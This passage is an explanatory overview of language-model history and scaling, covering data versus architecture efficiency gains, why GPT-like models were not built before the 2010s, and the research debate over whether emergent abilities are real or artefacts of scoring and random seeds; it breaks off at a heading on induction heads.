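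In September 2026, two researchers published an experiment that combined model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. A recipe included the network design, the method of adjusting the parameters and the learning-rate schedule. The oldest recipe was GPT-2's, and the newest came from OLMo 2, an open model. The text collections ranged from OpenWebText, a public imitation of WebText, to Ultra-FineWeb, whose makers selected pages with a classifier trained to predict which text improves a model. The researchers compared the models by their average score on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice, because loss would not have been a fair measure across different training texts.

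At 10¹⁹ operations, the newest text gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 over the oldest, or 1.51-fold a year, and the newest model recipe gave a gain of 3.7, or 1.24-fold a year. The two gains can't simply be multiplied, because changing both together gave about 15-fold over the six years (1.57-fold a year), while their product is 44-fold.

The researchers warn against applying the ratio to large models. Their largest runs used about 30,000 times less compute than GPT-3, and small models have little capacity to spare for poor text. Mohri and colleagues' results suggest that larger models are less sensitive to it. Many changes to model design also mainly keep very large training runs stable and affordable, a benefit that small experiments can't show.

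The results also depend on the choice of tests. The Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because such material helps little with everyday multiple-choice questions. Tests of programming might have ranked the collections differently. Another weakness is that the researchers carefully tuned only the learning rate, and they consider the figure for model recipes less certain than its error bars imply.

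These results are consistent with a large gain from the Transformer. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the comparison begins after the switch from LSTMs, to which Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the efficiency gain they measured. The modest factor of 3.7 also fits their low estimate for later refinements. The oldest text in the experiment imitates GPT-2's training text, so the 12-fold gain from data excludes the earlier move from newspaper sentences to varied web pages.

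## Why did the ingredients not come together earlier?

In 2001, two researchers at Microsoft assembled a billion words of training text, about as much as OpenAI used for GPT-1 seventeen years later. By 2001, neural networks had been predicting words for over a decade and a mechanism closely related to attention had existed for ten years, but none of this led to anything like GPT-1 at the time.

### Neural networks and translation before 2000

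Backpropagation works out how much each parameter contributed to a network's error, starting at the output and moving back through the layers. Several people had found early versions of it, according to *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?*, an essay by the research group MIT FutureTech. It came into general use after David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published it in *Nature* in 1986. One of their networks learned from 100 examples to complete statements about two family trees. In doing so, it developed a list of numbers for each of the 24 people, much as language models do for tokens. In 1990 Jeffrey Elman trained a recurrent network to predict the next word, the same task later used to train GPT-3, but on artificial sentences with a vocabulary of 29 words.

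In the early 1990s Jürgen Schmidhuber described a network that writes temporary parameters, or fast weights, for another network. In today's terms, the first network turns each input into a key k and a value v, and adds their product to a table W:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

Multiplying the table by a query q then gives

Wₜq = the sum, over all inputs i so far, of (kᵢ·q)vᵢ

The result is a sum of stored values, each weighted by how well its key matches the query, which is attention without the softmax. Because the table has a fixed size, similar keys get mixed up as it fills. Schmidhuber tried the idea on small artificial problems, and the hardware of the time could handle little else. *An Overview of the Intel TFLOPS Supercomputer* lists a 128-processor machine from 1990 that performed 2.6 billion operations a second. At that speed, training GPT-1 would have taken nearly a thousand years.

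In ordinary recurrent networks, the error signal tends to fade or blow up as it passes back through many steps. The LSTM, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997, could learn connections across more than 1,000 steps, but they tested it on artificial sequences, not text.

Researchers in translation did work with real text. IBM's Candide project, begun in 1988, learned from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament in English and French. To translate a French sentence f, a system of this type looks for the English sentence e with the highest value of

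P(e) × P(f | e)

Statistical systems that translated French into English scored each candidate translation using two factors. The first came from a language model and measured whether the candidate was plausible English. The second came from paired sentences and measured how well the candidate matched the French. Because the language model only had to help choose between candidates, its developers had little reason to ask whether it could do anything else.

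### A billion words, then two trillion

Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, wanted to improve a grammar checker, and before designing better methods they tested how existing ones performed with more text. The task was choosing between easily confused words, such as "then" and "than". Earlier work on this task had trained on less than a million words, and Banko and Brill used up to a billion. Accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase and was still rising at a billion words. A companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, reports that the worst method trained on about 20 million words beat the best one trained on 1 million.

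Banko and Brill studied the choice between easily confused words, such as "then" and "than", because well-edited text already contains the right answers. For most other tasks, people had to label the data by hand. Banko and Brill calculated that checking the grammatical label on each of a billion words would take 1.5 million hours and cost $15 million. They also tried letting programs label new text themselves. For "then" and "than", this raised accuracy from 96.2% to 97.2% with 100 million words, but accuracy fell to 95.9% with 500 million. Training on a billion words with the correct answers gave 98.8%.

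Next-token prediction needs no annotation, because the text already contains the right answer to each prediction. Choosing between "then" and "than" is a small version of the same task. But Banko and Brill recommended larger annotated collections and did not propose prediction as a way to learn other tasks. Their methods would also have reached a limit. Of the errors that one method still made after training on a billion words, 57% involved informative words that were missing from the training text, which more data might fix. In another 42%, the few nearby words that the method used were not enough to determine the answer.

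Google used much more text. In August 2006, *All Our N-gram are Belong to You* (Franz and Brants, 2006) described a collection of a trillion words, when most n-gram models used a few billion at most. The next year, in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007) trained n-gram models on up to two trillion tokens, more than six times as many as GPT-3 was later trained on. The largest model contained 300 billion word sequences.

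"Large Language Models in Machine Translation" simplified smoothing with a rule called Stupid Backoff, which made it feasible to use very large text collections. If the model has a count for the full sequence, it uses the plain frequency. If not, it drops the earliest word, looks up the shorter sequence and multiplies the result by a fixed penalty, such as 0.4. The scores no longer add up to 1, but with enough text, translations were almost as good as with Kneser-Ney smoothing.

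More text alone could not turn an n-gram model into GPT-3. With a vocabulary of just 10,000 words, there are 10²⁰ possible five-word sequences, so two trillion tokens can cover at most one in 50 million. Most of the rest are nonsense, but the model has no counts for the sensible ones either. Its counts for "profit rose" also don't help it with "earnings climbed". *Infini-gram* (2024) later rebuilt the n-gram model with a trillion tokens and sequences of any length, and used it to improve neural language models, not to replace them.

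### Moravec's case for computing power

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Moravec (1998) blamed AI's slow progress on hardware. Between 1960 and 1990 computers became about 100,000 times as powerful, but a typical AI program still ran at around 1 MIPS, or a million instructions per second. A computer with that speed cost a few million dollars in the 1960s, and by the mid-1980s a $10,000 workstation could match it. Researchers had used the falling prices to buy more machines instead of faster ones. After 1990 the power available to a single AI program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998.

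Moravec estimated that a program would need 1,000 MIPS to match the human retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he put the figure for the whole brain at 100 million MIPS, which he expected cheap computers to reach in the 2020s. The estimate is rough, and in *Robot Predictions Evolution* he recalls an earlier one, based on the number of neurons, that was a tenth as high.

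In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Hanson (1998) objected that Moravec's examples were one-sided. Progress had followed computer speed in chess, vision and speech recognition, but many AI researchers avoided those fields because they needed so much computation. They worked on problems where they thought the obstacle was a program's lack of knowledge. Hanson also asked whether progress depended on the typical researcher's computer or on the best one. If the typical computer mattered, firing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers should speed up the field.

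Moravec replied that AI never had the money for a supercomputer, and that most of the few supercomputers were used to design nuclear weapons or break codes. Giving 1% of AI laboratories the equipment of the other 99% would have put them about seven years ahead, but would have taken most of the field's funding. He agreed that intelligence also needs "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge", conceding part of Hanson's point. Language models have since weakened the distinction between knowledge and computing power, because they acquire their knowledge by using computing power to train on text.

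For language models, total training compute matters more than the speed that Moravec estimated. At one operation per instruction, a computer with 100 million MIPS would take about 100 years to train GPT-3. Moravec foresaw that manufacturers would train programs on supercomputers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the machines that would run them, and then copy the results. Training GPT-3 on such a supercomputer would take about five weeks.

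### GPT-3 on the supercomputers of 1997 and 2007

The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers by their sustained speed on Linpack, a program that solves large systems of equations. The fastest machine of November 1997 performed 1.338 trillion operations a second, according to TOP500's *ASCI Red*. TOP500's *November 2007* (2007) gives 478.2 trillion for BlueGene/L, the fastest ten years later. For GPT-3 on the older machine, the calculation is

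3.14 × 10²³ ÷ (1.338 × 10¹²) = 2.35 × 10¹¹ seconds

or about 7,400 years. The table repeats this for the other models.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | ASCI Red, 1997 | BlueGene/L, 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Transformer for translation, 2017 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 6.5 months | 13 hours |
| GPT-1, 2018 | about 8 × 10¹⁹ | 1.9 years | 46 hours |
| GPT-2, 2019 | about 1.2 × 10²¹ (assumed) | 28 years | 29 days |
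| GPT-3, 2020 | 3.14 × 10²³ | 7,400 years | 21 years |

GPT-3 was therefore out of reach in both 1997 and 2007. GPT-1 was barely possible in 1997, when training it would have taken two years on the world's fastest computer. By 2007 it would have taken a weekend. The blogger Dynomight similarly estimated that training GPT-2 would have taken 41 days on BlueGene/L as it stood in 2005.

By 2012, even training GPT-3 was conceivable. MIT FutureTech estimates that 10²⁶ operations on copies of Titan, the fastest supercomputer of that year, would have cost $12 billion in today's money. Training GPT-3 takes about 0.3% as many operations, which would have cost roughly $38 million by the same method. A single Titan running at a quarter of its peak speed would have needed a year and a half to train it.

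These figures are too optimistic. Supercomputers run Linpack unusually well and would have trained a network more slowly. Memory was also a limit. With the usual training method and 32-bit numbers, each parameter takes about 16 bytes, which hold the parameter, its latest correction and two running averages. GPT-3 would have needed 2.8 trillion bytes. The largest supercomputers of 1998 had about a trillion, by Moravec's account. BlueGene/L had more, but it was spread over many thousands of small processors, and someone would have had to write the software to divide one network among them. The machine was also already in use, running simulations for the US nuclear weapons programme.

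The calculation also covers only one successful run by someone who already has the recipe, but finding the recipe takes many failed or partial runs. A researcher in 2007 would have had to use an LSTM instead of a Transformer. If the LSTM needed 77 times as many operations, which is the gap extrapolated for typical 2017 budgets, BlueGene/L would have taken five months instead of two days to match GPT-1.

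### Was there enough text?

There was already enough text to train GPT-1 in 2001. OpenAI trained the model on about a billion words of books, going through them many times, and Banko and Brill had collected that much text by 2001. They cite an estimate that the web then held more than 500 billion readily accessible words.

For GPT-3, OpenAI kept only about 1% of the raw web text it started with. At the same rate, the web of 2001 would have yielded around 5 billion words, less than GPT-2's training text. Google's 2007 collection of two trillion tokens would have yielded about 20 billion, though Google may already have removed some low-quality text. OpenAI picked pages for GPT-2 using votes on Reddit, which opened in 2005.

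Access to text was also a problem. Google shared its trillion-word collection with other researchers, but only as counts of sequences of up to five words, which nobody could use to train a network to follow a whole page.

MIT FutureTech argues that text was never an independent obstacle, because cheap computers allowed so many people to go online and write it. That seems right for the web as a whole, but it doesn't explain why researchers made so little use of the text they had. Banko and Brill found that the average size of the training collections used in papers at a workshop on "very large corpora" had not grown between 1995 and 2000.

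### Missing methods

Dynomight lists techniques that researchers lacked in 2005, including the Transformer, modern tokenizers, Adam (a 2014 method for adjusting the size of each parameter's updates) and layer normalization (a 2016 method for rescaling the numbers inside a network). Bahdanau and colleagues introduced their form of attention in 2014. Residual connections, which make it possible to train networks with dozens of layers, became common after 2015.

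Some of these techniques mattered less than others. When Gundlach and colleagues replaced Adam with an older optimizer in a small Transformer, or changed the type of normalization, each change increased the compute needed by less than a factor of two. But they were altering a design that already worked, so their experiments can't measure how long it would have taken to get a deep network working without any of these techniques.

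MIT FutureTech attributes the lack of methods, like the lack of text, mainly to weak hardware. On this view, faster computers would have shown researchers earlier which ideas worked, and more people and money would have followed. Attention gives this some support, since a version existed in the early 1990s but nobody could test it on anything large. The claim is hard to prove, though, because more experiments might have produced any late invention sooner. The Transformer's designers were also trying to solve a problem that hardly existed before 2014, the slow training of large recurrent translation systems.

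### Habits and the hardware on offer

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Sutton (2019) blames researchers' preference for building human knowledge into their programs. He argues that computing power seems fixed over the few years of a research project, so adding such knowledge is one of the only ways to improve a program. Over a longer period, computing power grows enormously, and general methods that can use it, such as search and learning, overtake the hand-built ones. Sutton's examples include chess, Go and a 1970s speech recognition contest sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which statistical methods beat systems based on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

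Sutton's lesson fits the early decades of language research better than the later ones. He notes that statistics gradually came to dominate the field after the 1970s. By 2007, Google was already doing much of what Sutton recommends. Brants and colleagues' system had almost no linguistic knowledge in it and used more text than GPT-3, but its general method learned too little from each extra page. Researchers can't use the lesson to predict which general method will keep improving, and attention is itself a piece of human design. Hand-built methods were also reasonable at 1 MIPS, which was too slow for a large neural network.

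Researchers long kept their experiments small. They compared methods on shared collections of a million words or less so that anyone could check the results. This made progress measurable, but it favored the methods that worked best at that size.

In her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, Sara Hooker argues that research ideas often succeed because they suit the available hardware and software, not because they are better. Neural networks are her main example. Their central ideas existed by the end of the 1980s, but the networks need huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel, and ordinary processors work through instructions largely in order. Large networks became practical only when researchers adopted graphics processors, which were originally developed for video games.

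Moravec's experience shows why nobody built the right machine earlier. In 1992 he tried to run a robot program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors. The processors communicated so slowly that he never got more than about 40 MIPS from the machine, twice the speed of his desktop computer. He wrote that special-purpose machines generally took about five years to become usable, and that by then ordinary computers offered the same power for less.

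Google's data centres may be another case of the lottery. Counting word sequences is easy to divide among computers, because each can count its own pages and the results can then be added up. Training a neural network is much harder to divide, because the computers have to exchange corrections throughout. A company with thousands of ordinary computers therefore had a good reason to prefer counts. But suitable hardware did exist in 2007. BlueGene/L, in a weapons laboratory, was highly parallel and fast at the right kind of arithmetic, so the lottery explains what AI researchers could get hold of more than what was technically possible.

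### Why small experiments pointed the wrong way

Banko and Brill saw how a small test can mislead. They first trained the best known method on up to a million words and plotted accuracy against the amount of text, and the curve seemed to be levelling off. But if accuracy rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in text, the curve always appears to flatten on an ordinary axis. Going from 100,000 words to 400,000 improves accuracy almost four times as much as going from 700,000 to a million. On a logarithmic axis the same data form a straight line, and the line continued to a billion words.

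The ranking of methods also changed with the amount of text. A very simple method that recorded only the words on either side of the gap was among the best at a million words and the worst at a billion. Anyone choosing a method based on the smaller test could have picked the one that would benefit least from more text.

The same thing could have happened to the Transformer. Its advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, according to curves fitted by Gundlach and colleagues. The table applies those curves to a month of training on computers of the time, with a generous assumption of one useful operation per instruction for the two AI computers.

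| Computer | Operations in 30 days | LSTM compute ÷ Transformer compute |
|---|---|---|
| Typical AI computer, 1990 | 2.6 × 10¹² | 0.7 |
| Typical AI computer, 1998 | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ | 4 |
| ASCI Red, 1997 | 3.5 × 10¹⁸ | 37 |
| BlueGene/L, 2007 | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 190 |

All four rows lie outside the range of the experiments, so only the direction is reliable. A researcher who invented the Transformer in 1990 might have found it slightly worse than an LSTM and dropped it. By 1998 it would have looked better than an LSTM, but only by as much as many improvements that later prove unimportant. Only a test on a supercomputer would have shown a large gap, and the results of a small test would not have justified a request for supercomputer time.

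### Overlooked or out of reach

Before about 2000, the lack of computing power is enough to explain the delay. Schmidhuber could not have trained a large language model with fast weights, whatever his habits or theories. For at least another decade, there was neither enough computing power nor enough text to train GPT-3.

By 2007 a neural language model of GPT-1's size was possible in principle, and by 2012 a large company could easily have built one, but nobody had shown that it would be worth the effort. Dynomight contrasts this with the Moon landing, where engineers in 1961 knew the physics and the goal and could justify a huge investment. People working on language models in 2000 didn't know how to improve them, what that would cost or how good the result might be, so they proceeded in small steps, each justified by the success of the last. The writer Gwern recalls in *The Scaling Hypothesis*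 that even in 2020, GPT-3's continued gains from size surprised most people, including him.

An early attempt might not have persuaded many people. Without extra training, GPT-1 and the smallest GPT-2, a model of about the same size, did no better than very simple baselines at answering questions. A laboratory that had borrowed the BlueGene/L supercomputer for five months in 2007 would probably have produced a similar model. Its researchers could reasonably have concluded that models based on word counts were more worth pursuing.

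## Do abilities really appear suddenly as models grow, or only seem to?

Arithmetic was the first well-known case of an ability that seemed to appear suddenly while the loss fell smoothly. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 and seven smaller models of the same design with prompts that contained 50 solved problems followed by a new one. They generated 2,000 random problems for each task and gave no credit for an answer with even one wrong digit.

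### GPT-3's arithmetic by model size

| Parameters | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0% | 0.15% | 7.0% |
| 350 million | 4.1% | 0.45% | 16.3% |
| 760 million | 3.5% | 0.30% | 26.5% |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5% | 0.55% | 32.1% |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9% | 0.75% | 42.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9% | 0.90% | 51.6% |
| 13 billion | 55.5% | 8.4% | 57.5% |
| 175 billion | 100% | 80.4% | 71.2% |

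Trivia scores rose with each increase in model size. In three-digit addition, the six smallest models got between 3 and 18 of the 2,000 sums right, while the largest, GPT-3, got about 1,600. Memorised answers explain little of this, since the researchers found only 17 of the sums in the training text. GPT-3's mistakes often came from failing to carry a 1, which also suggests that it was calculating.

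The table makes the last jump look sharper than it was. Up to 13 billion parameters, each model is roughly two to three times as large as the one before, but the last is more than 13 times as large. Three doublings would have fit in that gap. But the gap can't explain why accuracy on two-digit addition rose from 11.9% to 55.5%, because that happened with less than a doubling in size.

These results are from 2020, and much smaller models can now add. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, got every answer right in tests of simple addition and subtraction, without special training in arithmetic.

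### The name "emergent abilities"

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, discussed GPT-3's addition along with two other cases. Versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing gives 25%, while the full 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%. Google's program-writing models improved very little over a hundredfold increase in size, but the share of their programs that worked then rose from 6% to 13% between 68 billion and 138 billion parameters. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to the weather, which is harder to predict for a single day than for a season.

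Some examples of sudden gains are weaker than others. The Gopher comparison includes no model between 6 billion and 280 billion parameters, and a rise from 6% to 13% is modest and doesn't start from zero.

Many more cases came from BIG-bench, a collection of over 200 tasks contributed by a large number of researchers. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jason Wei and colleagues gathered examples from BIG-bench and elsewhere of what they called emergent abilities, which small models lack and larger ones have. In their graphs, scores stay close to chance up to a certain scale and then climb well above it. The scale varies enormously:

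| Ability | Model family | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefiting from written-out steps in eight-digit addition | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Benefiting from written-out steps in mathematical word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Answering truthfully where people often hold false beliefs | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
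| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

On the truthfulness test, the smaller Gopher models did no better than guessing, and the largest did more than 20% better. GPT-3 had failed the word-meaning test in the last row, and Brown and colleagues suspected this was because it reads text in only one direction. Google's PaLM also reads in one direction. It failed with 62 billion parameters but scored well above chance with 540 billion.

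The size at which an ability appears can differ between models. Wei and colleagues reported that PaLM with 62 billion parameters did better than chance on 14 BIG-bench tasks, while GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion did not. They suggested that better training data and changes in design might explain the difference. Llama 3's arithmetic results fit this explanation well.

### How scoring can produce a jump

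In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that the models in these studies had probably improved smoothly, and that the apparent jumps came from harsh scoring, small test sets and too few large models to compare.

Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and its errors are independent. For an answer of L tokens,

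probability that the whole answer is right = p^L

average number of wrong tokens = L(1 − p)

For a ten-token answer, the two measures give very different pictures of the same model:

| Accuracy per token | Whole answer right | Wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.7 | 2.8% | 3 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

If a ten-token answer scores only when every token is correct, and errors are independent, raising per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.7 removes two errors per answer on average, but the model still fails almost every time. A later rise from 0.9 to 0.99 removes less than one error on average and more than doubles the score.

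Small test sets make the flat part of the curve look even flatter. A model that is right 0.1% of the time has a 90% chance of getting nothing right in a test of 100 questions, so a researcher would probably record its ability as zero. In a test of 10,000 questions, it would get about ten right. If there are only one or two large models, the steep part of the curve looks like a single step.

### Tests on GPT-3, BIG-bench and image networks

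Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the explanation by having the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI then offered to the public, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Accuracy jumped as the models grew, as in the earlier studies. The researchers then scored the same answers by edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct them, and found that performance improved steadily instead. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. Accuracy also fell as answers got longer, roughly as p^L predicts.

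With no model between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, this test could easily have missed a sharp bend. Brown and colleagues' figures include a 13-billion-parameter model, and the formula offers a way to allow for harsh scoring. If p is e raised to the power of minus the loss on the answer's tokens, then

−ln(accuracy) = L × loss

so the logarithm of the accuracy shows how the loss changes, whatever the length of the answer. For three-digit addition, L × loss was 4.89 at 2.7 billion parameters, 4.71 at 6.7 billion and 2.48 at 13 billion. By this estimate, the loss on the answers fell by 4% at one step and by 47% at the next, even though the second step was the smaller increase in size.

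That looks like a real bend, but *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) reports that a direct measure, the loss on the correct answers to sums, improved smoothly with size in this family of models. Both findings can be true if the models always gave their most likely answer, as is usual in such tests. Many answers can then change from wrong to right at about the same model size, when the right answer becomes more probable than the most likely wrong one.

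The same work describes "phases of learning", distinct stages that may exist even when the loss falls steadily. Asked for the first and second presidents of the United States, tiny models gave no sensible probability to either name. Larger ones favoured George Washington for both questions, and only the largest got both right.

For BIG-bench, Schaeffer and colleagues looked at which measures produced the jumps. They used a score for abruptness that the makers of BIG-bench had devised:

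(highest result − lowest result) ÷ √(median of the squared steps from one model to the next)

The score is negative if the model with the lowest result is larger than the model with the highest. For the GPT-3 figures above, the score is 321 for three-digit addition and 7 for TriviaQA. It doesn't account for how far apart the models are in size, so a wide gap can raise it.

At most 5 of BIG-bench's 39 preferred measures showed possible jumps by this score. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand, two measures accounted for more than 92% of the cases. One was exact match, and the other gives full marks if the correct option in a multiple-choice question has the highest probability and none otherwise. Both are common ways of scoring tests, so the 92% would be more informative if compared with their share of all BIG-bench results. Schaeffer and colleagues also warned that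 jumps could be found by chance, since about 220 tasks, 40 measures and 10 model families give some 88,000 combinations to search.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" then rescored tasks on which the scores of Google's LaMDA models had jumped as the models grew. The jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model assigns to all the options.

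Finally, the researchers deliberately created sudden jumps in image networks, where they knew of no earlier reports of such jumps. One family of networks compressed small photographs and rebuilt them, with an average error that fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted the photographs whose error was below a chosen limit, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. Networks that classify handwritten characters showed the same effect when the researchers gave credit only for labelling several images in a row correctly.

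These experiments show that scoring can create a jump, but not that it created all the reported jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues say that large language models may still have emergent abilities.

### Whole answers and loss thresholds

For many purposes, all-or-nothing scoring is the right measure. One wrong digit makes an invoice total wrong, and one misplaced symbol can stop a program from running. Someone who needs nine answers in ten to be entirely right will find every model below a certain size useless. Smooth progress per token may help forecast when a model will become useful, but the change in usefulness is still abrupt.

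Wei and colleagues had already considered in 2022 whether harsh scoring could explain the jumps. On six BIG-bench tasks with apparent jumps, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved even in small models whose scores stayed near chance. They argued that exact matching can't be the whole explanation, because jumps also occur on multiple-choice tasks. Those tasks don't require a model to get a whole string of tokens right, although they still give no partial credit.

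In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues tested this with measures that have no such cutoff. They trained more than 30 Transformers with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and compared them on 12 sets of questions. Models with the same loss had almost the same scores, whatever their size and amount of training. On eight sets, scores improved from the beginning as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and mathematical word problems in both languages), models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then gradually improved.

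For the two exams, Du and colleagues also measured the probability the models gave to the correct option, which stayed at the level of guessing until about the same loss. The Brier score improved earlier, but they explain why this isn't evidence of knowledge. A model that picks one of four options at random and gives it a probability of 100% has an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. A model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75, which is better only because it isn't overconfident. Part of the smooth improvement that Schaeffer and colleagues saw in LaMDA could have the same cause.

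A threshold in loss can look like a threshold in size. If all models train on the same amount of text, their loss follows

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

where N is the number of parameters, L∞ is the lowest loss that any size could reach with that text, and N₀ and α come from fitting the curve. A model reaches the threshold loss η once it has

N = N₀/(η − L∞)^(1/α)

parameters. More training text lowers L∞, so a smaller model is enough. That would explain why abilities that once required a huge model later turned up in small ones.

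In Du and colleagues' results, scores climb gradually after the threshold, so the curve bends more than it jumps. The figure of 2.2 applies only to their text and tokens. They did not try continuous measures on the word problems, which they still scored by exact final answer.

### Models of the same size can succeed or fail

Most published scaling curves show one training run per model size. But training starts from random parameters and processes the text in random order, both determined by a number called the seed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) asked how much of a jump in ability could come from the seed.

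They trained small Transformers from scratch on two tasks, using 200 seeds at each model size for addition and 250 for counting. For addition, the models were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers. To make the task easier, the models wrote the answer starting from the last digit, and markers showed which digits belonged together. For counting, the models had to list every number from one given number to another. They were trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested on sequences of 60.

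At many sizes, some models had learned a method that worked on longer problems, while others, identical except for the random seed, had not. By picking seeds, the researchers could produce a scaling curve that jumped suddenly or one that rose almost in a straight line.

The most common result across seeds jumped from failure to success at a particular size. The average over all seeds rose much more gradually, as did the share of models with at least 20% accuracy and the average accuracy within that group. A gradual change can look like a jump when only one model of each size is trained. Suppose models of five increasing sizes have chances of success of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. A researcher who trains one of each has a 57% chance of seeing every model fail up to some size and every larger one succeed.

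One change was abrupt even across hundreds of random seeds. Very small models never learned to add longer numbers, but some models did very well once they had three layers or, in the experiments that varied width, two attention heads per layer. Zhao and colleagues interpret this threshold as the minimum capacity for the task. Most models succeeded only at larger sizes, so a curve based on one run per size could put the minimum far too high.

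The trend for counting was less regular. Average accuracy fell for a while before rising again as the researchers widened the networks. It fell because the chance of a model succeeding dipped, while the models that did succeed kept getting better throughout.

To check whether harsh scoring had caused the split, Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure. They took the loss on the worst-predicted token in each answer, then averaged over all answers. They chose this measure because errors are rare, so an average over all tokens would hide them. The results still fell into two groups, but the measure is still strict, because one badly predicted token determines the result for the whole answer.

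Training large language models hundreds of times would cost too much, so for these Zhao and colleagues used a shortcut. They took two finished models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, and reset only the last attention layer and the output layer to random values. They then trained the whole network further on news text mixed with MMLU practice questions, and repeated this with 80 different resets. (For the larger model, they used only 20 when comparing different mixtures.)

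| Model | MMLU questions in the mixture | Results on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 5% | Most near 0% |
| 0.5 billion | 10% | One group near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| 0.5 billion | More than 20% | All around 25% or above |
| 1.5 billion | 10% | All around 25% or above |

The loss on the MMLU answers also split into groups, and a statistical test on the smaller model showed that this was very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). Some groups among the weakest models were visible in the loss but not in accuracy. The distribution of the ordinary training loss had a single peak, so the split was specific to MMLU.

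This experiment is weaker evidence about large models than the addition experiments are about small ones. All 80 versions inherited almost everything from the same pretraining, and the larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, is about a hundredth the size of GPT-3. Much of the split in scores also depended on whether a model answered in the required form. Guessing among the four options gives 25%, so a score near 0% means that a model didn't. The versions mainly differed in whether they picked up the habit of answering multiple-choice questions, and none recovered all that the full pretrained models had known.

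In a third experiment, the researchers trained small language models from scratch on artificial English sentences, using 80 random seeds for each setup. The models had to turn statements into questions. From "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", a model that has learned the grammar of the sentence forms "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A model that just moves the first auxiliary verb to the front produces nonsense. Both rules fitted the training questions but gave different answers on the test. Models with three layers clustered around 70% accuracy, following neither rule consistently. Models with six layers each learned one of the rules. Most learned the grammatical rule and scored 100%, while a few learned the wrong one and scored 0%.

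Zhao and colleagues' results undercut the strong claims on both sides. Some jumps remain under continuous scoring, because two models of the same size can differ in whether they have learned something at all. But a jump seen with only one training run per size doesn't establish the size at which an ability appears. The published curve for GPT-3's arithmetic has one model at each size, so nobody knows how much of the jump was luck.

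### A stricter meaning of "emergence"

Some researchers object to the word "emergence". Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, point out that in complexity science a system has emergent properties when a new, much shorter description can predict its behaviour without the underlying details. For example, an engineer can predict how water flows through a pipe from its pressure and density, without following any single molecule. Emergence in this sense has little to do with surprise and doesn't require an abrupt change.

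An abrupt change is not enough to show emergence either. Krakauer and colleagues compare a model to a program that works only once its last piece is in place. Performance jumps when the programmer adds that piece, but nobody would call the result emergent. They are also wary of comparisons with freezing or boiling water, because temperature is a single quantity, whereas "scale" in a language model means billions of separately adjusted parameters and a vast amount of human writing. If training on that writing has in effect programmed an ability into the network piece by piece, they would call the ability learned.

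Krakauer and colleagues hold that a curve of test scores, smooth or jagged, can't establish emergence. They require evidence that the network has formed, and uses, a simpler internal description of its subject. One candidate they discuss, OthelloGPT, involves no increase in model size. Its makers trained a Transformer only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. Krakauer and colleagues are cautious even here, because a later study described the representation as a large collection of rules of thumb, and they think the evidence that the network uses it to predict moves is weak.

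## What changes inside a network when an ability appears?

Test scores can't show how a network arrives at its answers, so researchers also compare checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different points in training. In Transformers, the clearest changes are in attention. Several abilities appear at about the time a few attention heads begin to attend to the right tokens.

### The formation of induction heads

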